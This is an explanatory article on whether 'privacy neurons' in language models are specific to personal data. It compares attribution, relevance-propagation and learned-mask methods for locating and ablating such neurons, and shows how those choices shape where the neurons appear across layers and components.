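# Are privacy neurons specific to personal data? How the claim is tested

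## What privacy neurons are, and four things "specific" can mean

A privacy neuron is a unit in a language model that some method has identified as helping the model output personal data from its training text. Researchers call this data personally identifiable information, or PII. It includes names, email addresses, phone numbers and anything else that points to a person. Privacy neurons attract interest largely because they are claimed to be specific to PII. If they are, an engineer can switch them off and the model will lose the personal data but keep all its other abilities. But "specific" has at least four meanings here, and a result that supports one can leave the other three unsettled.

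Suppose a company has trained a model on its old correspondence. A user types "The email address of Ruth Okafor is", and the model continues with ruth.okafor4471@halden.example, which is her real address. Actual models also reproduce personal information from their training text. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 pieces of personal information from the Pile, a large public body of training text. They gave Pythia models, which were trained on the same text, up to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came before each item. The largest model they tested completed 19.6% of the email addresses exactly, along with 14.2% of the IP addresses and under 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest, about one-fortieth the size, completed 2.3% of the email addresses.

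Which parts of the model produced Ruth Okafor's address, and what else do those parts do? Most of the dispute over privacy neurons is about the second question.

### Blocks, neurons and ablation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every block adds something to it. Each block has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer (also "MLP" or "FFN"). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe their usual roles in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at the word "is" can include the information that the sentence is about Ruth Okafor. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, and much of the recall of facts seems to happen there.

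A feed-forward layer works in two steps. It first computes a list of activations $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ from the incoming vector. It then multiplies each activation by a fixed vector of its own and adds up the results:

$$o = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

Each $h_i$ is one neuron, a single number that sets how much of the vector $v_i$ goes into the output. This line of research began on BERT-base, an older fill-in-the-blank model with 12 blocks of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all.

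Ablation means setting $h_i$ to zero, which removes its term from the sum, and running the model again. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, call this dropout; other researchers call it "deactivation" or "pruning". An engineer can make the edit permanent by deleting $v_i$ from the model's weights, which has the same effect because the second step is a plain sum.

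Memorisation can be defined by a model's behaviour alone. Subramani and colleagues count a string as memorised if the model outputs it exactly when given the tokens that preceded it in training and always choosing the most probable next token. Chang and colleagues also accept near-exact copies. Both definitions depend on the prompt, and neither shows where in the model the string is stored, or whether it is stored in any one place.

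### From knowledge neurons to privacy neurons

The idea of privacy neurons came from work on facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, about four per fact. Zeroing those neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average.

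They also tried to erase whole kinds of personal fact. For place of birth, they deleted the vectors of 20 neurons. BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, roughly doubled on birthplace sentences, from 1,450 to 2,996, but rose by only 1.1% on other relations. When they tried to erase work location, perplexity on other relations rose more, by 10.1%.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, applied this to private data and introduced the term "privacy neurons". They started from an acknowledged guess that a model might store private information in particular neurons, just as it seemed to store facts. They extended the scoring from single words to whole sequences such as phone numbers, and zeroed the highest-scoring neurons in a BERT model trained on the Enron emails, real staff emails that US regulators had made public.

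The explicit claim of specificity came a year later, when Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* that a small subset of neurons memorises PII and has "the property of PII specificity". They use "specificity" in two ways. Their method searches for neurons whose removal stops the model producing PII without harming its general command of language. Their test of specificity compares the neurons for one kind of data, such as names, with the neurons for another, such as dates. A model could have either kind of specificity without the other.

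Later work also divided privacy neurons by language. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) located them separately in several languages, and called the neurons common to all of those languages universal and the rest language-specific.

### Four senses of "specific"

Suppose a researcher finds a set of neurons for Ruth Okafor's address and ablates them, and the model no longer produces the address. The meaning of "specific" depends on what the model should still be able to do after the ablation.

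Privacy specificity requires that ordinary text survives. The model continues a recipe or a contract clause as well as it did before.

Category specificity requires that other kinds of PII survive. The model has lost the email address and still gives Ruth Okafor's phone number.

Record specificity requires that other people's data of the same kind remain intact. For example, the model no longer gives her address but still gives her colleague Tom Brandt's.

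Value specificity concerns what the neurons carry. The model can still produce something that looks like an email address, with a name, an @ sign and a plausible domain, and it still ends Halden staff addresses in halden.example. It has lost only the fact that hers begins with ruth.okafor4471. This sense is easy to overlook because a model can often get part of a personal detail right without having memorised it. Subramani and colleagues found that area codes were five times as likely to be correct as full phone numbers. If the surrounding text is about Dallas, the neurons behind a correct area code may carry geography and nothing private.

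None of the four implies any other. For each one it is possible to describe a neuron that has that property alone:

| The only property it has | What the model needs the neuron for |
|---|---|
| Privacy specificity | Any personal detail after a phrase like "you can reach her at": every kind of detail, for everybody, with no particular string attached |
| Category specificity | The @ sign in every email address, and also in social-media handles and computer code |
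| Record specificity | Anything about Ruth Okafor: her address, her phone number, and a newspaper story about her sailing |
| Value specificity | The digits 4471, in her address, in a stranger's address and phone number, and in a catalogue's part numbers |

Barez and colleagues give a formula that makes the dependence on the comparison plain. Write $s(S,B)$ for the performance that the model loses on behaviour $B$ when a researcher ablates the set $S$. Then

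$$\text{Specificity}(S,B) = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

where the sum runs over the target behaviour and whatever control behaviours the researcher has chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablation costs 40 points of accuracy on Ruth Okafor's address, 1 point on ordinary text, 35 on phone numbers and 38 on her colleagues' addresses. With ordinary text as the only control, the score is 40/41, or 0.98. With phone numbers it is 40/75, or 0.53, and with her colleagues' addresses 40/78, or 0.51. With a single control, 0.5 means no specificity whatever. The same neurons look almost perfectly specific or hardly specific at all, and the score is uninterpretable until one knows the controls.

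Chang and colleagues found that even the methods that were best at erasing one memorised sequence picked out neurons that also mattered for other memorised sequences, so those neurons were not record-specific.

### Responding to PII and being needed for it

All four definitions use the word "matter", which can also mean two things. A neuron responds to PII if its activation rises when PII is about to appear. It is needed for PII if the model fails to produce the PII without it.

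Imagine a neuron that fires strongly whenever the text reaches an email address and stays near zero otherwise. Its vector pushes towards the @ sign, but a dozen other neurons push the same way, and when a researcher zeroes it Ruth Okafor's address comes out exactly as before. That neuron responds and is not needed. Now imagine one that looks dull. It fires at the same middling level on recipes, court judgments and email addresses. Zero it, though, and the digits 4471 come out wrong. That neuron is needed, and a researcher who looked only at activations would never pick it. (The recipes may need it too, which an experiment on addresses alone would miss.)

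Dai and colleagues found that zeroing the neurons with the highest estimated contribution lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, while zeroing the most active neurons lowered it by 1.5%. The most active neurons were almost as active on random text.

A unit can also be active only for the right thing and still matter little to the network. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) scored units in image classifiers from 0 (equally active for every class of image) to 1 (active for one class only), then ablated them one at a time. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's score and the damage from ablating it was 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage.

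In language models, neurons selective for something are sometimes also needed for it, but results are mixed, so each case has to be tested. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), researchers removed neurons selective for the doer of an action. Performance on that role fell by 2.9% and 1.9% in the two smaller models but rose by 1.9% and 14.4% in the two larger ones. This is weaker evidence than a plain ablation because the models were trained further after the removal, which gave them a chance to recover. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), by contrast, ablating neurons selective for one meaning of an ambiguous word raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and left the other meaning largely intact. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), a study of neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 models, reports that how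 cleanly the languages separate depends on whether neurons are ranked by activation or by estimated effect.

Ablation can miss a neuron's role, because if several neurons do the same job, removing any one of them changes nothing. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns against reading much into single-neuron ablations for this reason. Importance scores for single neurons may also not be repeatable. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons for their importance to reasoning on two separate halves of its data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.059 for single neurons, about what chance would give, and 0.781 for groups of 100. These figures may not hold for PII, but they are a reason to treat "needed" as a property of sets of neurons.

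A drop in leakage is also weak evidence without a comparison. Wu and colleagues measured leakage by exposure, a logarithmic score of how highly the model ranks the true phone number among all possible ones. Zeroing their privacy neurons lowered exposure from 15.5 to 9.8, but zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 12.5, a little over half the effect.

### Why one would expect neurons to be shared

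The neurons behind Ruth Okafor's address may also have other functions, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test for polysemanticity, which also requires that intervening on the neuron change the model's behaviour for each of the unrelated things.

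The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that cuts across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Packing features together this way causes interference, because an active feature can look like weak activity in its neighbours. Interference does less harm when features are rare, because they are seldom active together.

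One person's email address is an extremely rare feature. If large models behave like the toy ones, they should store it across neurons that usually do other things, so record specificity should be hard to find in single neurons.

Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Some functions also depend on largely separate neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers ablated the 0.1% of neurons most important for a language task. Performance fell by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains, such as physical reasoning. Privacy specificity would be plausible if personal data formed a domain of that kind, but personal data may equally be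 just another subject that the language neurons process. In either case, the result would not help distinguish Ruth Okafor's neurons from Tom Brandt's.

### What depends on it

The practical question is whether a company can remove personal data from a finished model without retraining or breaking it. In an encouraging early result, Wu and colleagues zeroed 200 neurons to suppress 20 phone numbers, and perplexity rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. The results were much worse when they zeroed 2,000 neurons to suppress 1,000 numbers. Perplexity rose to 3.81, and exposure fell only slightly, from 8.32 to 8.03. Chen and colleagues also found that recall of general text began to decline once they switched off more than 2% of neurons.

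Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, tried Wu and colleagues' approach on five newer models and found that it multiplied perplexity on unseen text by at least 26. They say this is because the approach doesn't compare records with the same records stripped of PII, so it cannot separate neurons that carry identities from neurons that carry useful context. Their own method makes this comparison. It removed 1.6% of neurons, counting both attention and feed-forward units, and cut an attacker's accuracy at guessing masked PII by a factor of up to 7.4. Perplexity stayed within 16% of its original level for most of the models.

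Which sense of "specific" matters depends on who is asking. The company wants privacy specificity so that its model keeps working. If Ruth Okafor asks the company to remove her address, she needs record specificity, because otherwise the removal will also damage the model's recall of everyone else's address. An auditor who checks the result should care about value specificity, because a model that can no longer write any email address will also pass a leak test for hers.

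## Choosing the candidate neurons

Any test of specificity must first select which neurons to test, and even BERT-base has tens of thousands. Researchers have two main ways of narrowing them down. DEPN, the method of Wu and colleagues, scores each neuron and keeps the highest scorers. Chen and colleagues instead train an on/off switch for every neuron. The two methods favour different neurons, which partly determines how specific the chosen neurons look.

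### How DEPN scores a neuron

DEPN starts from one record, which consists of a context $X$ and a private string $Y$ with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$. For example, $X$ might be "The email address of Ruth Okafor is" and $Y$ her address. BERT fills in blanks and does not write from left to right, so Wu and colleagues simply multiply the probabilities that it gives to the missing tokens:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid X)$$

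They then take one feed-forward neuron, whose normal activation on this record is $\bar h$, and compute its attribution score:

$$\text{Att} = \frac{\bar h}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\left(Y \mid X,\; h = \tfrac{j}{m}\bar h\right)}{\partial h}, \qquad m = 20$$

A technique called integrated gradients computes this by setting the neuron to 5% of its normal activation and measuring how steeply the probability of the private string rises as the activation increases. It repeats the measurement at 10%, 15% and so on up to 100%, then averages the 20 slopes and multiplies by $\bar h$.

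The slope measured only at a neuron's normal activation could be misleading. Suppose a neuron raises the probability of Ruth Okafor's address from 0.10 to 0.99, but the whole rise happens before the neuron reaches half its normal activation. The slope at the normal activation is then close to zero, and the neuron looks irrelevant. Averaging the slope along the whole path captures the rise. With enough steps, the score comes to 0.89, which is how far the address's probability would fall if a researcher ablated that neuron alone. DEPN therefore tries to estimate whether the prediction depends on a neuron, which is more useful than knowing whether the neuron responds to PII.

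The score used in practice is slightly different, because the last formula in Wu and colleagues' derivation divides each token's slope by the token's probability, which gives the slope of the log-probability. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.09 then counts as much as a fall from 0.01 to 0.001. *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to GPT-2 and prints the formula without the division, so the tokens whose probability changes most in absolute terms dominate the score.

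Computing twenty slopes separately for every neuron would take more computation than ablating each neuron in turn, which the score is meant to avoid. Shaaban and Elmahallawy, who also use integrated gradients, scale all the neurons in an attention or feed-forward block together, so one pass gives a slope for each of them. The scores in a block then add up to roughly the effect of removing the whole block, but an individual score no longer necessarily matches the effect of removing that neuron alone.

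Wu and colleagues compared DEPN's score with the older knowledge-neuron score, which handles one token at a time. On phone numbers, zeroing the neurons selected with the older score left exposure at 10.75, only about one point higher than with DEPN's score. Most of the benefit therefore came from the general approach and not from scoring whole strings.

Another difficulty is that, in BERT, DEPN measures a neuron's contribution at the position of the missing token, while ablation removes the neuron at every position in every text. A neuron can get a high score for what it does at one missing token and do something unrelated everywhere else. Shaaban and Elmahallawy changed the score to cover all positions for this reason when they adapted DEPN to newer models.

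### Pooling over many records

For a single record, DEPN keeps the $z$ neurons with the highest scores. For a batch, each record votes for neurons according to its scores, and DEPN keeps the $z$ neurons with the most votes. Wu and colleagues set $z$ by hand and increased it with the number of records. According to Shaaban and Elmahallawy, the released code counts a vote when a neuron scores at least 10% of the record's top score. The 2024 method of Wu, Dong and colleagues uses the same 10% threshold, then typically keeps the neurons that pass it in more than half of the records.

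A cutoff defined relative to the top score is unstable, because one neuron with a very high score raises the cutoff for all the others. When Shaaban and Elmahallawy applied DEPN's rule to three newer models and three datasets, it selected between 0.01% and 1.17% of the neurons. Loosening the thresholds also makes zeroing the selected neurons look more harmful. In GPT-2, zeroing just over 10 neurons left perplexity at 8.75, slightly better than the original 8.83, while zeroing more than 2,500 raised it to 16.74.

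Pooling also tends to exclude neurons that are specific to one record. Suppose an engineer pools 20 email addresses. A neuron that matters only for Ruth Okafor's address gets one vote, while a neuron that helps with every email address gets 20. The more-than-half rule therefore excludes the neuron for her address. If the resulting set isn't record-specific, that is very little evidence about whether the model contains record-specific neurons, because the procedure would have excluded them.

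Evidence from GPT-2 fits this. Wu, Dong and colleagues chose neurons using 22 phone numbers, then zeroed those neurons. Exposure fell for 20 of the 22 numbers, but also for 22,901 of the 27,357 numbers that the model had not memorised. Average exposure fell much more for the chosen numbers (from 22.36 to 12.47) than for the unmemorised ones (from 8.62 to 8.28), so the neurons were related to the targets. But the experiment didn't compare these neurons with random ones, and the original DEPN experiments had shown that zeroing random neurons also lowers exposure.

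Dai and colleagues, in their search for knowledge neurons, pooled across several wordings of one fact, which tends to discard neurons tied to a particular phrasing. DEPN pools different people's data and has no such filter. This may explain a result that Wu and colleagues present as a sign of robustness. They took phone numbers that had all followed the words "Contact me at" in training, zeroed the privacy neurons, and then prompted the model in six ways:

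| Prompt | Exposure before | Exposure after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact me at | 12.52 | 9.77 | 2.75 |
| Contact me at : | 11.20 | 9.40 | 1.80 |
| Contact me: | 12.50 | 9.68 | 2.82 |
| Call me at | 12.31 | 11.82 | 0.49 |
| My phone number is | 13.41 | 12.96 | 0.45 |
| You can call me at | 13.04 | 12.84 | 0.20 |

Exposure fell with every prompt, but it fell by 1.80 or more with the three that begin "Contact me" and by less than 0.5 with the others. Neurons that carried the digits themselves should matter whatever the prompt. These look more like neurons that connect a certain phrase to a phone number, although the model might also use different neurons to reach the same digits from different phrases.

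Pooling can even make a set of neurons specific by definition. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* also selects neurons by gradient attribution, and counts a neuron as language-specific unless it appears in every language. Under that rule, a neuron shared by all but one of the languages still counts as specific to each language where it appears.

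The choice of records also matters. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried picking records in the DEPN style, where a name counts as memorised if the model ranks its tokens highly. This test doesn't use a second model that never saw the records, so it can't show which words were easy to guess. Of the 101 names it produced, 29 were the greeting "Dear", which the name detector had mistaken for a name. Attribution on such a record will find neurons that help predict a greeting. The mistake barely affected their own pruning method, which cut an attacker's accuracy from 11.96% to 5.65% with these records and to 5.32% with properly checked ones. But their method also compares each record with a copy that lacks the personal data, and DEPN doesn't.

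### Scoring by relevance propagation

Attribution doesn't have to use gradients along a path. LDEDE, a 2026 framework for finding and editing privacy neurons, uses layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, LRP starts with the model's output and hands it back layer by layer. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

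$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores in each layer add up to the output. Neurons that reduced the output can have negative scores.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is attractive because it scores every neuron in one backward pass. But in transformers, its scores can differ from the effects measured by removal. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the mismatch to two likely causes. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and the relevance scores are sensitive to how credit for the product is split. Errors also arise when relevance passes back through the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. A neuron with high relevance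 for a phone number may therefore not be needed to produce it, and only ablation can show whether it is.

LRP applied to PII alone also shares a weakness with DEPN. It divides credit for the output among all the neurons that contributed to it, including those that help with any text.

### How Chen and colleagues learn a mask

Chen and colleagues look for a whole set of neurons at once. They multiply each neuron by a gate $m_i$, where 1 leaves the neuron unchanged and 0 removes it, and search for gates that stop the model producing PII. The model's weights stay fixed.

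The difficulty is that training works by small adjustments, and a switch that is either on or off has nothing to adjust. Their solution is the hard concrete distribution, which makes each gate a random draw whose odds can change gradually:

$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i} + \log\alpha_i\right)\right), \qquad m_i = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\; s_i(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma\right)\right)$$

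The only trainable number is $\alpha_i$, and a larger $\alpha_i$ makes neuron $i$ more likely to stay on. The randomness comes from $\mu_i$, a fresh draw between 0 and 1. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and a small temperature $\beta$ pushes the result towards 0 or 1. The second formula stretches that range to run from $\gamma = -0.1$ to $\zeta = 1.1$, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many gates land on exactly 0 or exactly 1.

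Chen and colleagues start every $\alpha_i$ at 2 and set $\beta$ to 0.025. With those values, a gate is fully on in about 65% of draws, fully off in about 32%, and partly on in the remaining 3%. A gate at 0 or 1 has zero slope with respect to $\alpha_i$, so only the draws in between can be used to measure how a small change in $\alpha_i$ would affect the model's output.

After training, the randomness goes and each gate takes a fixed value:

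$$m_i = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\; \sigma(\log\alpha_i)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma\right)\right)$$

This is exactly 0 when $\alpha_i$ is 1/11 or less and exactly 1 when it is 11 or more. A value between 0 and 1 reduces the neuron's activation without removing it, so the size of the final set can depend on the cutoff a researcher chooses.

Three quantities determine which way the $\alpha_i$ move. Training pushes all of them down. The PII loss is the log-probability of the private tokens:

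$$\mathcal{L}_m = \sum_{i=1}^{I} \log P(x_{p+i} \mid x_{<p+i})$$

Pushing it down makes the model less likely to produce them. The language-modelling loss is the one that models normally train on, and it protects the model's ability to predict text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The sparsity penalty keeps the set small:

$$R(m) = -\frac{1}{|m|}\sum_{i=1}^{|m|} \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_i - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

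Each term in this sum is the probability that a gate is not fully off. Because the sum has a minus sign in front, $R$ is lowest when nearly every neuron stays on.

The algorithm goes through the training text passage by passage. For each update it draws a new set of gates, runs the masked model, and adjusts the $\alpha_i$ to lower either $\mathcal{L}_m + \eta R$ or $\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \eta R$, alternating between the two. The updates on $\mathcal{L}_m$ switch off neurons that help the model predict PII, and the updates on $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ switch back on any that it needs to predict the text as a whole.

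As printed, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ covers every token in a passage, including the private ones, and on those tokens it is the exact opposite of $\mathcal{L}_m$. If both kinds of update used the same passages and equal step sizes, they would cancel out on the PII, and training would not push the mask to remove it. The masks did reduce leakage, so something in the implementation must prevent the cancellation. Using different text for the two updates would prevent it, as would an optimiser that rescales the steps.

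The weight $\eta$ sets the penalty for each neuron switched off. As Chen and colleagues lowered it, the share of neurons in the set rose from nearly zero to 3.5%, where the model recalled almost no PII. They chose $\eta = 5$ as a compromise between forgetting PII and remembering other things. They conclude that a small subset of neurons memorises PII, but the size of that subset depends partly on their choice of $\eta$.

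### What each method can and cannot find

DEPN tests only feed-forward neurons, so a researcher who uses it will find privacy neurons only in feed-forward layers, even if others exist elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' masks also cover the query, key and value units inside attention. Queries and keys determine which earlier words the model draws on, and values determine what it takes from them. Switching off a query unit can therefore stop the model from producing an address by preventing it from drawing on the name "Ruth Okafor", even though the stored address is unchanged.

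The methods also treat backup neurons differently. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the digits 4471, a score based on single neurons is near zero for both, but optimizing a mask can show that removing the pair stops the model from producing them. If the model instead needs five neurons together and fails when any one is missing, DEPN gives each a high score, while the sparsity penalty favors a mask that removes one and leaves the other four. A mask therefore identifies a small set of neurons whose removal breaks the output, and this set may not include every neuron involved.

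There are also many ways to break an output. $\mathcal{L}_m$ has no floor, so making a single token of the address, such as the @ sign, extremely unlikely can lower it as much as making every token moderately unlikely. Chen and colleagues print two examples of what their masked models write. In one, the model should have matched an email address to its owner, Robert A. Parry, but produced a garbled version of another name from the prompt. In the other, taken from a court record, it wrote "the" where a person's name belonged. Both failures lower the PII loss, but in the first the model could still write names and had lost the right one, while the second is what one would expect from a model that has become less likely to write names at all.

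### How the choice biases the result

To write ruth.okafor4471@halden.example, a model has to process English, predict that an email address comes next, copy the name from the prompt, add an @ sign and retrieve the domain of Ruth Okafor's employer. Only the digits 4471 are hard to produce unless the model has memorised her address. Attribution on the likelihood of the whole string gives credit to neurons that contribute to any of these steps. Neurons that are strongly active on every kind of text have a further advantage, because the score multiplies the average slope by the activation. Since these neurons score well on many records, they also get many votes in the voting step.

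Membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data, shows a similar pattern. In *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability Are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights*, Fang and Kim (2026) found that a very small number of weights accounted for a model's vulnerability to this attack, and that the same weights contributed to its performance on new data. Deleting those weights would have damaged the model, so Fang and Kim rewound them to earlier values and fine-tuned them. Their result doesn't concern the recall of PII, but it shows that a small set of weights can be crucial to a privacy leak without being specific to it.

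An invented example with three neurons shows how far the two methods can disagree. A neuron's effect is how much log-probability the model loses when a researcher removes it. In this example, the neurons' effects add up, the mask's two losses count equally, and ordinary text contains no PII.

| Neuron | What it does | Cost on Ruth Okafor's address | Cost on ordinary text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
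| A | Helps with grammar in all text | 6.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |
| B | Produces the @ sign, in addresses and elsewhere | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | Pushes towards the digits 4471 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

DEPN ranks the neurons only by how much removing each one hurts prediction of the address, which gives the order A, B, C. If it can remove one neuron, it removes A, the grammar neuron. If it can remove two, it also removes B, the @ neuron. The mask weighs the harm to prediction of the address against the harm to prediction of ordinary text, which gives the order C, B, A. With a sparsity penalty of 2.7 per neuron removed, the mask removes only C. With a penalty of 1.0, it also removes B. It does not remove A at any penalty.

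A researcher now tests both sets, which come from the same three neurons in the same model, for privacy specificity. The test on DEPN's set badly damages the model's ordinary text, so the researcher concludes that privacy neurons are not specific. The test on the mask's set barely affects ordinary text, which leads to the opposite conclusion.

A mask trained to spare ordinary text will usually spare the text it was trained on, so its specificity is partly built in and does not show that the mask is simply the better method. Suppose neuron C also supplies the digits 4471 in a catalogue's part numbers, and the mask's training text contained no catalogues. The mask will still choose C, and C will look perfectly specific until someone asks the model for a part number. Evidence of specificity therefore has to come from text that was not used to train the mask, preferably from a different source.

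Chen and colleagues report results on "general information", which they describe as random information other than PII, but they don't describe separating the text used to train the mask from the text used to test it. Even so, the mask did not fully spare general information. In their smaller model, on court records, it cut accuracy on PII from 31.9% to 18.1% and on general information from 59.1% to 50.2%.

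DEPN has the opposite bias. Its attribution scores don't favor neurons that can be zeroed without harming ordinary text, so good predictions on ordinary text after zeroing are stronger evidence of specificity. Wu and colleagues measured a small rise in perplexity on a validation sample of the Enron emails after zeroing 200 neurons. This evidence is weaker because the sample came from the same body of emails as the phone numbers, and because they tuned the number of neurons for each model. If they watched perplexity while tuning, the test has a little of the mask's circularity.

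## Measuring how the neurons spread over layers and components

Once a method has picked its privacy neurons, their location is the easiest thing to measure. A researcher counts how many lie in each layer and in each component: queries, keys, values, the attention output and the feed-forward layer. If the neurons clustered, an engineer could search and edit only that part of the model. Published counts conflict, partly because researchers count in different ways.

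### Counts, rates and shares

Suppose a method selects $K$ of a model's $N$ neurons, and $n_c$ of them lie in a part $c$ that has $N_c$ neurons in all. Then

$$\text{rate}_c = \frac{n_c}{N_c}, \qquad \text{share}_c = \frac{n_c}{K}, \qquad \text{expected count}_c = K\,\frac{N_c}{N}$$

The rate is the percentage of that part's neurons that the method selected. The share is the percentage of the selected neurons that lie in that part. The expected count is the average number of neurons that would lie in that part if $K$ neurons were drawn at random.

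The smallest GPT-Neo model has 12 layers, each with 3,072 feed-forward neurons and 768 query units. If a method selects 2% of each, it gets about 61 feed-forward neurons and 15 query units per layer. The method has no preference for either type, but a chart of the counts would show four times as many feed-forward neurons because each layer has four times as many to select from.

Transformer layers are usually all the same size, so rates and shares show the same pattern across layers. They show different patterns across components, which differ in size.

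A random draw also varies from one attempt to the next. A draw of 2% of all the query, key, value and feed-forward units in this model will usually include 46 to 77 neurons from any one feed-forward layer and 8 to 23 of the same layer's query units. The share of query units drawn from a layer can therefore range from 1% to 3% by chance. With 12 layers, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one layer's total falls outside its usual range.

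### A nearly flat profile in GPT-Neo

Chen and colleagues learn an on/off mask over the neurons and report the rate of privacy neurons in each layer. In GPT-Neo, they found privacy neurons spread almost uniformly across the layers, apart from a dip at layer 3. This counts against the idea, which they took from research on image classifiers, that memorisation happens only in the later layers.

The nearly flat profile is weaker evidence that the model stores PII everywhere, because the chart would look much the same if the mask had picked many of its neurons more or less at random. Chen and colleagues plot the variation between datasets, but not how much a random draw would vary, and they give no figure for the size of the dip.

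They also found a significantly higher ratio of privacy neurons in feed-forward layers than among query, key or value units, and concluded that feed-forward layers are the main store of personal data. They define a layer's "ratio" as its selected neurons divided by all its neurons, but use the word for components without redefining it. If they calculated the component ratios the same way, privacy neurons are more concentrated in feed-forward layers. If the component ratios are instead shares of all selected neurons, part of the difference arises because feed-forward layers have more neurons. In the smallest GPT-Neo, selecting neurons at equal rates would put 57% of them in feed-forward layers and 14% in each of the other three components.

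### Opposite profiles for two kinds of text

Shaaban and Elmahallawy fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 32 layers each, on two collections of text containing PII: the synthetic ai4privacy dataset and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In each model they selected 9,437 neurons, 1.6% of the total, by comparing records with versions stripped of PII. They report the distribution of these neurons as shares. The rates below are calculated from those shares and the layer sizes. Each layer has 4,096 attention neurons and 14,336 feed-forward neurons.

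| Model and text | Share in first 16 layers | Share in last 16 layers | Share in attention | Attention rate | Feed-forward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 50% | 50% | 22.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B, synthetic text | 56.8% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, synthetic text | 73.6% | 26.4% | 34.6% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Mistral-7B, court records | 22.3% | 77.7% | 30.1% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
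| Llama-3.1-8B, court records | 33.0% | 67.0% | 28.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

With this many neurons, a random draw would rarely put the first 16 layers more than about one percentage point away from 50%, so chance can't explain these profiles. On synthetic text, the neurons peaked in layer 1 and again in layers 10 to 14. On court records, they peaked in layers 20 to 23 of Mistral-7B and 26 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. Shaaban and Elmahallawy conclude that memorised PII has no fixed location in the network. The reversal within each model is good evidence for this, because the architecture and selection method stayed the same.

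Chen and colleagues probably didn't miss a reversal of this kind by averaging over datasets. Averaging could hide one, since for Llama-3.1-8B the average of the two profiles puts 53.3% of the neurons in the first half, which looks almost flat. But Chen and colleagues' plot also shows the variation between datasets, where such a large reversal should have been visible, and one of their datasets was also drawn from the European court. Other differences between the two studies might matter more. Chen and colleagues searched for a small set of neurons whose removal suppresses PII, while Shaaban and Elmahallawy scored neurons one by one in models they had just fine-tuned on the records.

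### Attention or feed-forward

The studies also disagree about components. In all four of Shaaban and Elmahallawy's cases in the table above, most of the selected neurons are feed-forward neurons, but relative to the number available, attention neurons are selected at 1.4 to 2.5 times the rate of feed-forward neurons. Chen and colleagues found the reverse.

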